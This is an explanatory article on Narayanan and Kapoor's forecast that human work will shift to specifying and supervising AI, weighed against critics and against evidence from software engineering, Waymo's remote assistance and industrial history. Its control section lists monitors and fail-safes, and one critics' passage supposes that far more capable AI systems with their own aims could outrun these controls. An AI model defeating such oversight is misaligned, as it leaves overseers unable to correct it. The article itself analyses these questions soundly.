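# Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that human work will become specifying and supervising AI

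## What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, and why

*AI as Normal Technology* is a long essay on the future of artificial intelligence by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written a book, *AI Snake Oil*, on what AI can and cannot do. Most of the essay concerns economic change, safety and policy. In its second part, they predict that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend a growing part of their working lives telling AI systems what to produce and keeping those systems under control.

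Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not mean that it is minor, as some readers have thought. They expect AI to spread over decades, as those technologies did, because firms, habits and laws change slowly even when the technology changes fast. They also think people can and should stay in charge of it, and they reject the picture of AI as a coming "superintelligence" that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, and put their expectations for labour at the aggressive end of what economists predict. They have kept to this view since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation founded on the belief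 that AI will transform society at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by what the systems can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "an increasing percentage of human jobs and tasks will be related to ...". They use "AI control" to cover all the ways people keep AI systems doing what they want, from audits before release to mechanisms that halt a system when something goes wrong. They also expect growth in task specification, the work of stating exactly what an AI system should produce, and add that it is part of control on a broad enough reading of the term.

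### The argument

Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasons in two parts of the essay, and these can be arranged as an argument in five steps. The first step is about prices. Once a machine can do a task, the cost of doing it falls, and so does its value compared with human labour. People then turn to whatever machines cannot yet do, perhaps to tasks that do not exist today. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the strong conclusion that even if AI one day automates everything people now do for a living, human labour need not become superfluous, because the set of valuable tasks will have moved. The pattern is familiar from economic history. But this step does not establish which tasks people will move to, and it assumes that there will still be some that AI does not do as well and as cheaply.

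In the second step of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI acting alone should be compared with people who can use the same AI. People have become powerful through tools and knowledge while their biology has barely changed, and AI is another tool, so a better AI system makes both more capable. AI alone does clearly better only where human limits, mainly speed, are decisive. Chess is the standard example, because a person teamed with a chess program can do little better than defer to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

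In many other tasks, the world itself limits how well anyone can perform. Some events are partly random, which leaves an error nobody can remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained people are already close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan summarized the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference.

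The argument depends mostly on this second step. If AI working alone did better than a person working with AI in most jobs, the person checking its output would be in the position of the chess player, and the later steps would be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, saying that control is much more tractable *if* they are right that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

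Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human work to include specifying what AI should do. They write that anyone who has tried to outsource software or product development knows that saying unambiguously what you want is a surprisingly big part of the effort. A client who hires outside programmers still has to decide what the program should do, and the same is true if a machine does the coding. They offer no measurements to support this point, only an appeal to experience that many managers will recognise.

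The fourth step places the human worker between AI systems that do different tasks. Suppose one system analyses a company's sales and another plans its production. A person checks the analysis and tells the second system what to plan for. This slows things down, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms will always be tempted to remove such pauses and let AI carry out the whole job, which is end-to-end automation. But people can then no longer follow what happens in between, so errors become harder to catch and control weakens. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these risks to act as "a natural check" on end-to-end automation.

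The last step in the argument is that firms have a financial reason to maintain this check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, so firms will pay for control out of self-interest. They think market forces will provide most of the incentive, and that regulation "can and should" reinforce them. The argument assumes that firms bear the cost of their systems' mistakes, but it doesn't depend on their goodwill. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this condition can fail. They cite self-driving cars as an industry in which the careful companies prospered, and social media as one in which market forces arguably fell short.

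### What counts as control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of AI control focus on two extremes. One is model alignment, training an AI system to make safety decisions itself. The other is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must approve every decision or action the system takes. They see a small role for each but place more hope in the approaches between them.

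Their first examples are auditing and monitoring. Auditors assess how well a system meets its stated goals, both before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring happens while the system runs, and a person steps in when the system behaves in ways its operators don't expect. Most of their other examples come from older branches of engineering and computing.

| Field | What the authors take from it |
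|---|---|
| System safety | Fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state; circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold; back-ups for critical components |
| Cybersecurity | "Least privilege": a system can reach only the data and tools that its task requires |
| Formal verification | Methods for establishing that safety-critical code, including code written by AI, meets its specification |
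| Human-computer interaction | Designs that let people reverse what a system has done |
| AI safety research | Language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe; systems that learn when to pass a decision up to a person; agents whose activity people can see and read; simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable but less reliable ones |

Much of AI control, as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, runs without anyone watching. A circuit breaker trips by itself, and a language model can vet another AI system's actions. People design these controls, set the thresholds and decide what to do when an alarm goes off. So AI control could increase a lot while the hours people spend on supervision, meaning checking, correcting and answering for what an AI system does, increase much less. The essay does not separate the two, and its prediction about jobs concerns only the hours people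 spend.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to human-in-the-loop review on practical grounds. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles ten thousand claims a day and staff must approve every one. The insurer saves little by automating if staff read each claim properly, and if they don't, they are approving claims without checking them. A rival that drops the review can also undercut the insurer on price. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in most settings this form of review either becomes ineffective or loses out to something less safe. They stress that it is only one model of oversight, "and an extreme one". They also warn lawmakers against rules that recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not, because such rules give firms no reason to develop anything in between.

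This is in some tension with the fifth step of the argument, in which firms that control their AI well gain a competitive advantage, because here the firm that controls its AI most closely is at a disadvantage. The two claims are consistent only if good control becomes cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor do predict increasing innovation in methods of control, and their forecast about work depends on that more than they make explicit in the essay.

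### The factory and the truck

Narayanan and Kapoor answer readers who find the prediction radical by arguing that a "near-total redefinition" of work has happened before. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. Machines took over more and more of it, and people invented many ways of operating, controlling and monitoring the machines. In a modern factory, workers watch over automated assembly lines, program robots, run quality checks and coordinate the response when equipment breaks down. They also do some jobs that need more dexterity or thought than the machines have. On this view, future offices will resemble today's factories, except that the automated work will be cognitive instead of manual.

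The comparison shows that work can change this much without disappearing, but not that AI will have the same effect, because looms and robot arms were never likely to take over the monitoring as well. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the second step of their argument to rule out AI doing so.

Their other example comes from Karen Levy, whose 2022 book *Data Driven* deals with truck drivers and workplace surveillance. Levy points out that truckers do far more than drive. They keep refrigerated food at the right temperature and flatbed loads secure, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make repairs, guard valuable goods, load and unload, talk to customers, fill in forms, and spend hours edging towards a free delivery bay. Levy expects intelligent systems to take over some of these tasks, but much later than highway driving. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the transformation already under way, but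 it illustrates their first step better than it illustrates the prediction. A driver who unloads freight while software handles the motorway has moved to a task that remains unautomated, but is not controlling an AI system. Levy's example suggests that a good deal of future work may be neither specification nor supervision, but tasks that have not been automated. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the factory, where some tasks requiring dexterity are left to people, allows for that too.

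### How far the prediction reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they call the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they consider plausible, and attach no probabilities to it. In this outcome, human work changes over decades. AI becomes far more advanced than it was in 2025, but nothing that could be called superintelligence exists, a concept they consider incoherent in its usual form. They say only "We do not know" about what comes after that. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics.

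They also make no claim about how many jobs there will be. Their prediction is about the share of human work that goes into controlling AI, which could rise even if the total amount of work fell. They list "massive job losses in specific occupations" among the risks of AI. They don't promise that jobs are safe or that everyone will become a manager of AI agents, and they expressly reject the idea that a person will sign off on everything AI does.

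Read strictly, the prediction is modest. It includes no percentage or date, and a rise from two per cent to six in the share of working time spent specifying and supervising AI would satisfy it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect far more, since they write of a near-total redefinition of work, but they give no threshold at which they would count themselves wrong. The prediction would fail most clearly if AI took over more and more tasks while the share of human work spent specifying and supervising it stayed the same or shrank.

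### Later versions

Narayanan and Kapoor have put the prediction more strongly elsewhere. One of Narayanan's World Bank slides reads, "most tasks in the future will be about specification & AI control". "Most" is a bigger claim than "an increasing percentage", and the slide lists specification first rather than as a supplement. The preceding slide is more cautious. It compares generative AI with the internet, which came to mediate most knowledge work over a few decades, devastating some professions but augmenting the vast majority of jobs.

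A year later, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) likened the software engineer of the future to a crane operator. AI agents do the heavy cognitive lifting, and supervising them "becomes most of the human's job". This fits their decide-execute-deliver model, in which AI compresses the middle part of knowledge work and leaves people to choose what to do and take responsibility for the result. The June essay also adds a reason to expect people to stay in charge. In 2025 they relied mainly on the market to keep people in that role, because unreliable AI is unprofitable. Now they add that even if the technical barriers fall, society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. The prediction could therefore hold even if AI becomes reliable enough to run unsupervised at a profit, but part of it becomes a recommendation.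 They had already called their framework "as much a prescription as a prediction" in their 2025 guide.

The fullest restatement is Narayanan's keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, whose transcript appeared as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan repeated the crane example and added one about boats. In a rowing boat, the rowers also steer. When engines replaced rowing, steering became specialised work, with complicated control panels and dozens of roles. Narayanan expects AI research to change in the same way. Building a system is largely a verifiable task, meaning that success is easy to check, and AI keeps getting better at such tasks. Evaluation, which for Narayanan includes deciding what properties an AI system ought to have, is "very resistant to automation", so more of the field's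 effort will shift to it. Narayanan suggested that perhaps half of the papers at such a conference should be about evaluation, but admitted that the number was a guess. Narayanan leads a team that evaluates AI agents, and so has both close knowledge of this work and a stake in the answer.

In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people contribute less and less. The September 2025 guide had dealt with that possibility mostly by arguing that the obstacles to AI's impact lie outside the laboratory, and admitted only in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. In Seoul, Narayanan made the exception part of the opening argument and said that the future in which people keep steering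 was "not guaranteed". Narayanan still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because reliability, regulation and the unwritten knowledge of each profession would take decades to deal with.

By the autumn Narayanan was treating human supervision of AI as something to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), he and the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger argued that full automation is only one direction AI could take and that too much research pursues it. They want "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can step in. They imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce finished programs directly, without source code that an engineer could read. They think such agents would replace software engineers instead of amplifying their abilities, and they want to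 give other professions the equivalent of readable code.

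## The critics' case that AI will specify and supervise too

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is that specifying and supervising are also cognitive tasks, and if machines can now do the thinking, there is no obvious reason they could not learn these two. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle and dexterity and left the thinking to people. A power loom could not decide what cloth to make or judge whether a customer would accept it, so mill owners still needed people for both. An AI system that can draft a contract, however, can probably also read one and find the mistakes in it.

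In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) knows of no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, "including manage other AIs". To teach AI a task, theahura argues, a developer only has to pay enough people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next round of training. Supervision seems well suited to this kind of training, because every correction a person makes to an AI system's work is also an example of how to correct it.

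The same post contains what theahura calls a little proof by induction. Suppose that AI ends up with any job it does better than a person, and that it does everything better. Then it ends up with every existing job and any new ones it creates. theahura admits that the dispute is about whether AI will do everything better, so as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor the proof assumes most of what it needs to show. But it does show a gap in the usual appeal to history, because earlier automation creating new jobs for people does not settle who will do the next ones.

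The assumption that AI will take every job it does better than people is also doubtful. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2025) imagines machines that outperform people at every economically useful task, and argues that people would still have work. Robots that fold laundry faster than a human cleaner already exist, but the cleaner is cheaper. Even if Lionel Messi were the world's fastest knitter, it would make no sense for him to give up football to knit. Machines would likewise be used where they are most valuable, leaving the remaining work to people.

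Comparative advantage would still leave people with work, but not necessarily the work Narayanan and Kapoor predict. People would do the tasks at which AI outclasses them least, which could be folding laundry as easily as supervising AI. They also might not earn a living wage. In some of Susskind's own models, wages fall to zero as the set of tasks left to people shrinks.

Susskind comes closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view on what he calls moral limits. Many people believe that a human should pass criminal sentences or decide to fire a weapon, and most researchers assume that people should do the work of aligning AI with human values. Much of this is supervision. Susskind thinks the limit is firm only for those who would want a human to decide no matter how much better the machine's decisions became. Someone who wants a human doctor because doctors can explain themselves may lose that reason,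 since a doctor pressed to justify a diagnosis soon falls back on intuition, and an AI system may come to give better explanations. The same applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 argument that society can choose to keep people accountable. If voters want accountable humans only because they expect fewer errors, they will keep that choice only while they still expect this.

### Is there a ceiling at human level?

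In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at tasks such as political forecasting. The group accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason to put the limit at human level. An observer in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional pundits. An observer in 2010 would have chosen the individual "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and one in 2020 would have chosen teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the current record-holders, teams with simple automated tools. Since the record had moved three times in forty years, there is fair reason to doubt that it has stopped moving.

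The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about control. It considers their methods valuable while AI is near human level, partly because they give people time to find better ones, and accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI never gets much further. But it thinks they would be inadequate against far more capable systems with aims of their own, much as a secure web connection would be inadequate against a foreign intelligence agency that is after you. This argument is about safety, but it also has a consequence for work. A supervisor who cannot follow what a system is doing cannot correct it, so an employer has little reason to pay for supervision. The argument depends on the group's forecast that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years of 2025. Narayanan has since named recursive self-improvement as the development that could end the framework.

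Narayanan and Kapoor have also conceded part of the objection from the start, since their Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes AI systems that oversee other AI systems among its methods of control. Their prediction requires people to stay at the top of the hierarchy, but there could be very few of them.

### What happened in chess

Chess is the one well-documented case in which people went from playing, to partnering with a machine, to watching it play. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov championed "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. For some years such teams could beat programs playing alone, and Kasparov presented them as a model for the wider labour market. But the programs improved, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after a day of training against itself, played a hundred games against the best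 existing program without losing. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything.

Human chess survived anyway, and has become more popular, because people like to watch other people play. But professional players don't specify or supervise anything. If other occupations went the same way, people might keep some of the work without doing the specifying and supervising that Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

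The order of events also affects how to read present evidence. Human judgement improved the machine's play at first but later stopped doing so, and no one could have told from the early teams' success how long it would last.

Protein structure prediction is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that chess is exceptional because it rewards speed. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods in predicting the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades, and slow reactions had not held them back. The parallel with chess is loose, though, because researchers had relied mainly on laboratory instruments and their own software. AlphaFold replaced older tools more than it replaced people's judgement, and biologists still decide which proteins to study and why.

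Theorem proving is harder to explain by speed. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and AI systems have since settled other famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Speed can still explain these results if it includes trying more approaches in a week than a mathematician does in a career. But speed in that sense covers almost any advantage a computer could have, so it would no longer be true that most work doesn't reward speed. Planning a factory's output or drafting a patent, for example, also goes better if you can try a thousand versions.

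Mathematics is also unusual, though, because a famous conjecture comes with its specification already written. Checking is partly mechanical too. A proof checker is a program that verifies a formal proof line by line, so no person needs to follow the argument, although someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that human limits rarely matter, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a hospital or a ministry will need people to decide its goals. Narayanan's more recent distinction between tasks whose success is easy to verify and the work of deciding what counts as success fits the mathematics better than the 2025 appeal to speed did.

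Radiology has so far gone the opposite way from chess. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that radiologists are in higher demand, partly because the population is ageing. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain such cases by pointing out that a job is a bundle of tasks that somebody must perform together. A radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells other people and signs the report. The critics' best answer is that the cleared products are narrow tools and that a general system could learn the rest of the bundle. A decade of radiology can't refute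 that, but it does show that AI can perform one of a job's tasks for years without taking over the whole job.

### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". The obvious objection is that this is true by definition. A person using an AI system can always copy its answer, so they need never do worse than the system does alone. When the AI improves, the person's assisted performance improves too, and the comparison counts that gain as human ability. The claim holds even in chess, where anyone can match the best program by playing the moves it recommends.

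An employer cares whether the difference, *T* − *A*, is worth a wage. In chess the difference is roughly zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement would still be true if the difference were zero in every occupation, so the statement alone cannot support a forecast about work. The difference can also be negative, because a person who overrules a better system makes the result worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor do have a defence. The sentence is part of an argument about power, where the question is whether AI will have abilities that people cannot draw on, so it is reasonable to count the person and the tool together. They also make predictions that could turn out false. Their prediction about forecasting isn't circular, because it compares AI with trained people who have only *simple* automated tools, not with people who can copy the AI's answer. But forecasting and persuasion are a small part of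 what people are paid to do, and for most other work they offer a general expectation without a comparable test.

### Where displaced workers went

The comparison with factories implies that people go on to run the machines that take over their work, but while some did, many did something else. This weakness does not depend on how capable AI becomes.

Bootmaking in Victorian England fits the comparison best. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and a worker using the new methods could produce more than four times as much as one using the old. The economic historian Hillary Vipond traced the effects through more than 170 million census records. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, England had about 220,000 bootmakers in 1851 and still had about 213,000 in 1911, because cheaper boots sold in greater numbers. But the work had changed completely,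 with 152,000 craft jobs lost and 144,000 new ones created, according to Vipond's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). The new workers were machinists, riveters and operators, with foremen, managers and clerks to coordinate them.

Even here, few craftsmen became machine operators. Most kept their jobs, and young men stopped entering the craft. Vipond thinks the change was so gentle in large part because it was slow. Besides, a machinist who guided leather under a needle was using a tool, which is quite different from supervising an automatic process.

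Hand spinners fared much worse. Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain around 1770, roughly 8 per cent of the population. The new factory districts offered too little work to replace the jobs lost to machines, and unemployment and underemployment continued into at least the 1830s. The economic historians Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory jobs in the 1790s paid perhaps twice what hand spinners had usually earned. But there were far fewer of these jobs at first, and the women and children who had spun at home could not get them.

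The closest historical parallel to office automation may be the telephone exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that adopted mechanical switching at different times. Mechanical switching eliminated most operator jobs, which were held largely by young women. Later generations of young women were no less likely to work, but they went into clerical and service jobs, including some new kinds of work. Ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working.

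In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern across the whole US economy. They linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and patents, and found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. They then compared the wording of patents with descriptions of what workers do and of what occupations produce. Inventions resembling an occupation's products or services, which tend to make its output better or more varied, led to new kinds of work, but inventions resembling the workers' own tasks did not. If AI mainly does what workers already do, this finding gives little reason to expect new specialties to emerge around it. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly in the past four decades than in the four before, while the boost from inventions that improve or diversify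 output has not grown.

New work also tends to go to people who didn't do the old work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that younger and more educated workers are over-represented in new work, which matches what happened to the bootmakers and the telephone operators. A claims clerk whose tasks AI takes over is therefore not the most likely person to supervise the AI.

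Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that job titles are a poor test of their prediction, because supervising AI may become part of nursing, accounting and teaching, as using a computer did, without ever becoming a separate occupation in the census. This reply is plausible and fits their wording about "jobs and tasks". It also makes the change they predict less like the one in factories, where running the machines was a job in itself.

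### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Driverless taxis show how much live supervision a mature AI system gets. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's answer, which is that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars cover over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty.

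When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstruction, it sends an agent a request for advice, and its software may reject the advice it gets. The agents do not watch the cars. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, that requests per mile have fallen materially, and that staffing will change accordingly.

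Suppose a conventional taxi firm has 3,000 drivers on shift and 300 mechanics, cleaners and other staff. It replaces the drivers with software and 70 remote agents. Supervision rises from none of the firm's work to 19 per cent, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but almost nine in ten jobs disappear. If better software then halves the number of agents, supervision falls to about 10 per cent of the work, so its share need not keep rising. Cheaper rides might increase demand and enlarge the fleet, but at the original ratio of agents to cars, the fleet would have to grow about 43-fold for remote assistance to employ as many people as driving did.

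Seventy is too low a figure for the people who control Waymo's cars, if control has Narayanan and Kapoor's broad sense. Engineers test the software, professional drivers validate it, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme in 2025. Waymo also stresses that it needs many mechanics, electricians and cleaners, and says that hundreds of jobs support its operations in the cities it serves. Most of those workers look after cars and buildings rather than supervise AI. Some drivers do change jobs in the way the factory comparison suggests. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, has retrained former vehicle operators with commercial licences as remote assistance specialists.

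These supervisors' contribution is harder to establish. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) records that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. It also describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote human assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

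## What AI has done to the work of software engineers

Software engineering is the first occupation with enough evidence to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Engineers were unusually quick to adopt coding agents, which are very capable AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps from a short instruction. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that by early 2026 one agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, accounted for more than 5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, the dominant website for hosting software projects. They think this is almost certainly an undercount, because developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

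Few rules restrict who or what may write software, so Narayanan and Kapoor infer that most other professions will be better protected from disruption than software engineering. Engineers can also run automatic tests on a program and undo a bad change in seconds, whereas a nurse can't undo a wrong dose. That makes AI's mistakes less serious in software, but it also makes the checking easier to automate, so people could stop supervising AI here sooner than elsewhere.

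### Deciding, executing and delivering

In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers. Deciding covers framing the problem, writing the specification and planning. Executing covers designing and writing the code. Delivering covers testing, connecting the program to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it if it fails. Engineers switch between these layers throughout a project rather than completing them in order. All three require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the setting in which people will use the program.

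In this decide-execute-deliver model, AI has already compressed execution so much that making it instant and perfect would change little. Deciding and delivering remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think better AI alone will shrink them. To decide what to build, somebody has to weigh users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. AI can take over some of these decisions, but it can then make them for a firm's rivals too, so they stop giving the firm an advantage. Human judgement then "migrates upward" to harder questions, and they see no limit to this because software keeps getting more complex. They also think today's AI is so unreliable that a team would risk its own survival by delivering critical code it had not tested and understood.

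The argument about deciding supports the claim that firms will need human judgement, but it is weaker on how much they will need. Suppose AI chooses a product's database, then its screen layouts, then its features. Someone may still have to choose which customers to serve, but one person can make that choice for a product that forty engineers used to build. The argument about delivery holds only if AI stays unreliable or society chooses to keep people accountable even if AI becomes reliable.

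### How much of the job was coding

The effect of faster coding on software engineers' work depends on how much of that work was coding. In his Seoul keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan put the executing layer at "maybe one-third" of the work. *Today was a Good Day*, a 2019 study by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analysed 5,971 responses in which Microsoft developers described their working days, and concluded that developers spend little time on development. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the study's summary of earlier research, in which coding took from 9 to 61 per cent of the time. Its co-author Tom Zimmermann said on the Microsoft Research Podcast (2019) that Microsoft engineers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one, or 20 and 14 per cent of an eight-hour day.

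Much of the variation in estimates of how long software engineers spend coding comes from how "coding" is defined. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) puts it at 11 to 16 per cent of the week in surveys with detailed lists of activities, but at over 60 per cent where it includes debugging and tidying up existing code. It also cites a study of 78 professionals, observed for 3,148 hours, who spent about 58 per cent of their time working out what programs did.

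*Time Warp* (2025), a detailed survey of Microsoft developers, found that they spent about 11 per cent of their week on coding, 12 per cent on meetings and other communication, 9 per cent on debugging, 6 per cent on designing new systems and 5 per cent on reviewing code. So most of their work outside coding was neither specification nor review in any narrow sense. If AI removed all the coding and nothing else changed, the share of time engineers spend in meetings would grow along with the shares they spend on specification and review.

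### What faster coding does to the other layers

Suppose coding takes a third of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. A job that took 100 hours would then take about 71, with 67 for deciding and delivering and about 4 for coding. The engineer could produce about 1.4 times as much in the same working week. Deciding and delivering would take up 94 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent.

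If coding takes a fraction *c* of the time and becomes *k* times faster, the job takes 1 − *c* + *c*/*k* of its former time, and the outer layers' share rises to (1 − *c*)/(1 − *c* + *c*/*k*). The result depends heavily on which estimate of *c* is right.

| Coding's share before | Time for the same job, after an eightfold speed-up | Output per engineer | Outer layers' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
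| 9% | 92% | 1.1 times | 91% → 99% |
| One-third | 71% | 1.4 times | 67% → 94% |
| 61% | 47% | 2.1 times | 39% → 84% |

The share of time spent deciding and delivering rises in every row, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, although no project needs more time for either. In the one-third case, an engineer working 40 hours a week would go from about 27 hours of deciding and delivering to nearly 38, spread over more projects. A rising share is weak evidence that AI creates supervisory work, because faster coding alone would raise it.

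The rise in the outer layers' share is also weak evidence that they resist automation. If AI also halved the time spent deciding and delivering, the job would take about 37 hours instead of 71, and the outer layers would still account for 89 per cent of that time. Their share would return to 67 per cent only if AI sped up all three layers equally, and by then the 100-hour job would take twelve and a half hours.

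### Much more code, somewhat more software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on who used which tool. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year would have been unreliable, since some of its members were probably using AI privately.

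They looked at several generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return the result. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into the main program, and a release is a packaged version for users.

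| Weekly output | Autocomplete alone | Interactive agents alone | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 8.4 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Summaries of the study quote different numbers because they use different measures and different sets of tools. The "180 per cent more activity" is the increase in commits with all the tools combined. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code eightfold and releases by 20 per cent, while a 30 per cent rise in releases accompanied a seventeenfold rise in lines of code. Narayanan and Kapoor pair the eightfold rise with the 30 per cent, which understates the contrast they wanted to draw.

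Developers may adopt a tool just as they are starting a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting gain in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a gain of about 23 per cent, far below the 109 per cent for interactive agents.

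They explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with further effort, such as review. The two are poor substitutes, so extra code helps little without more effort. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where anything below 1 means that the inputs are complements. With their fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if AI helped with nothing else.

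The actual gain with agents is larger than that, and Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests. They describe the bottleneck as moving up the chain and expect that the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study as strong evidence that the human bottlenecks remain. It is good evidence that they remained in 2025, when most of the developers in the study adopted agents, but it also suggests that AI had begun to ease them. The model can't show how quickly this is happening because, as Demirer and colleagues stress, it is highly simplified.

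The study also has limits as evidence for the prediction. It covers public projects, not the internal software that many engineers work on. Its estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool. Most importantly, Demirer and colleagues measured output, not how developers spent their time. They show that something other than writing code limits how much software gets finished, but the pattern would be the same whether developers were waiting for a colleague's approval or checking an agent's work.

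The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps did not grow. Developers may be building more apps that nobody wants, which would make good decisions about what to build more valuable. The limited time people have for apps could also explain the pattern, and Demirer and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

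### From writing to correcting

Few researchers have directly measured how AI changes the way engineers divide their time, and the early evidence pointed away from Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied open-source developers who got free access to GitHub Copilot when it was mainly an autocomplete tool, and found that they shifted towards coding and away from project management. This makes sense, since autocomplete helps people get more done in each hour they spend typing code.

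Agents seem to have reversed the shift. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. Screen recordings showed that on these tasks they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. The trial was small and the tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed today. The change in how they spent their time is more likely to have lasted, because it results from having AI write the code.

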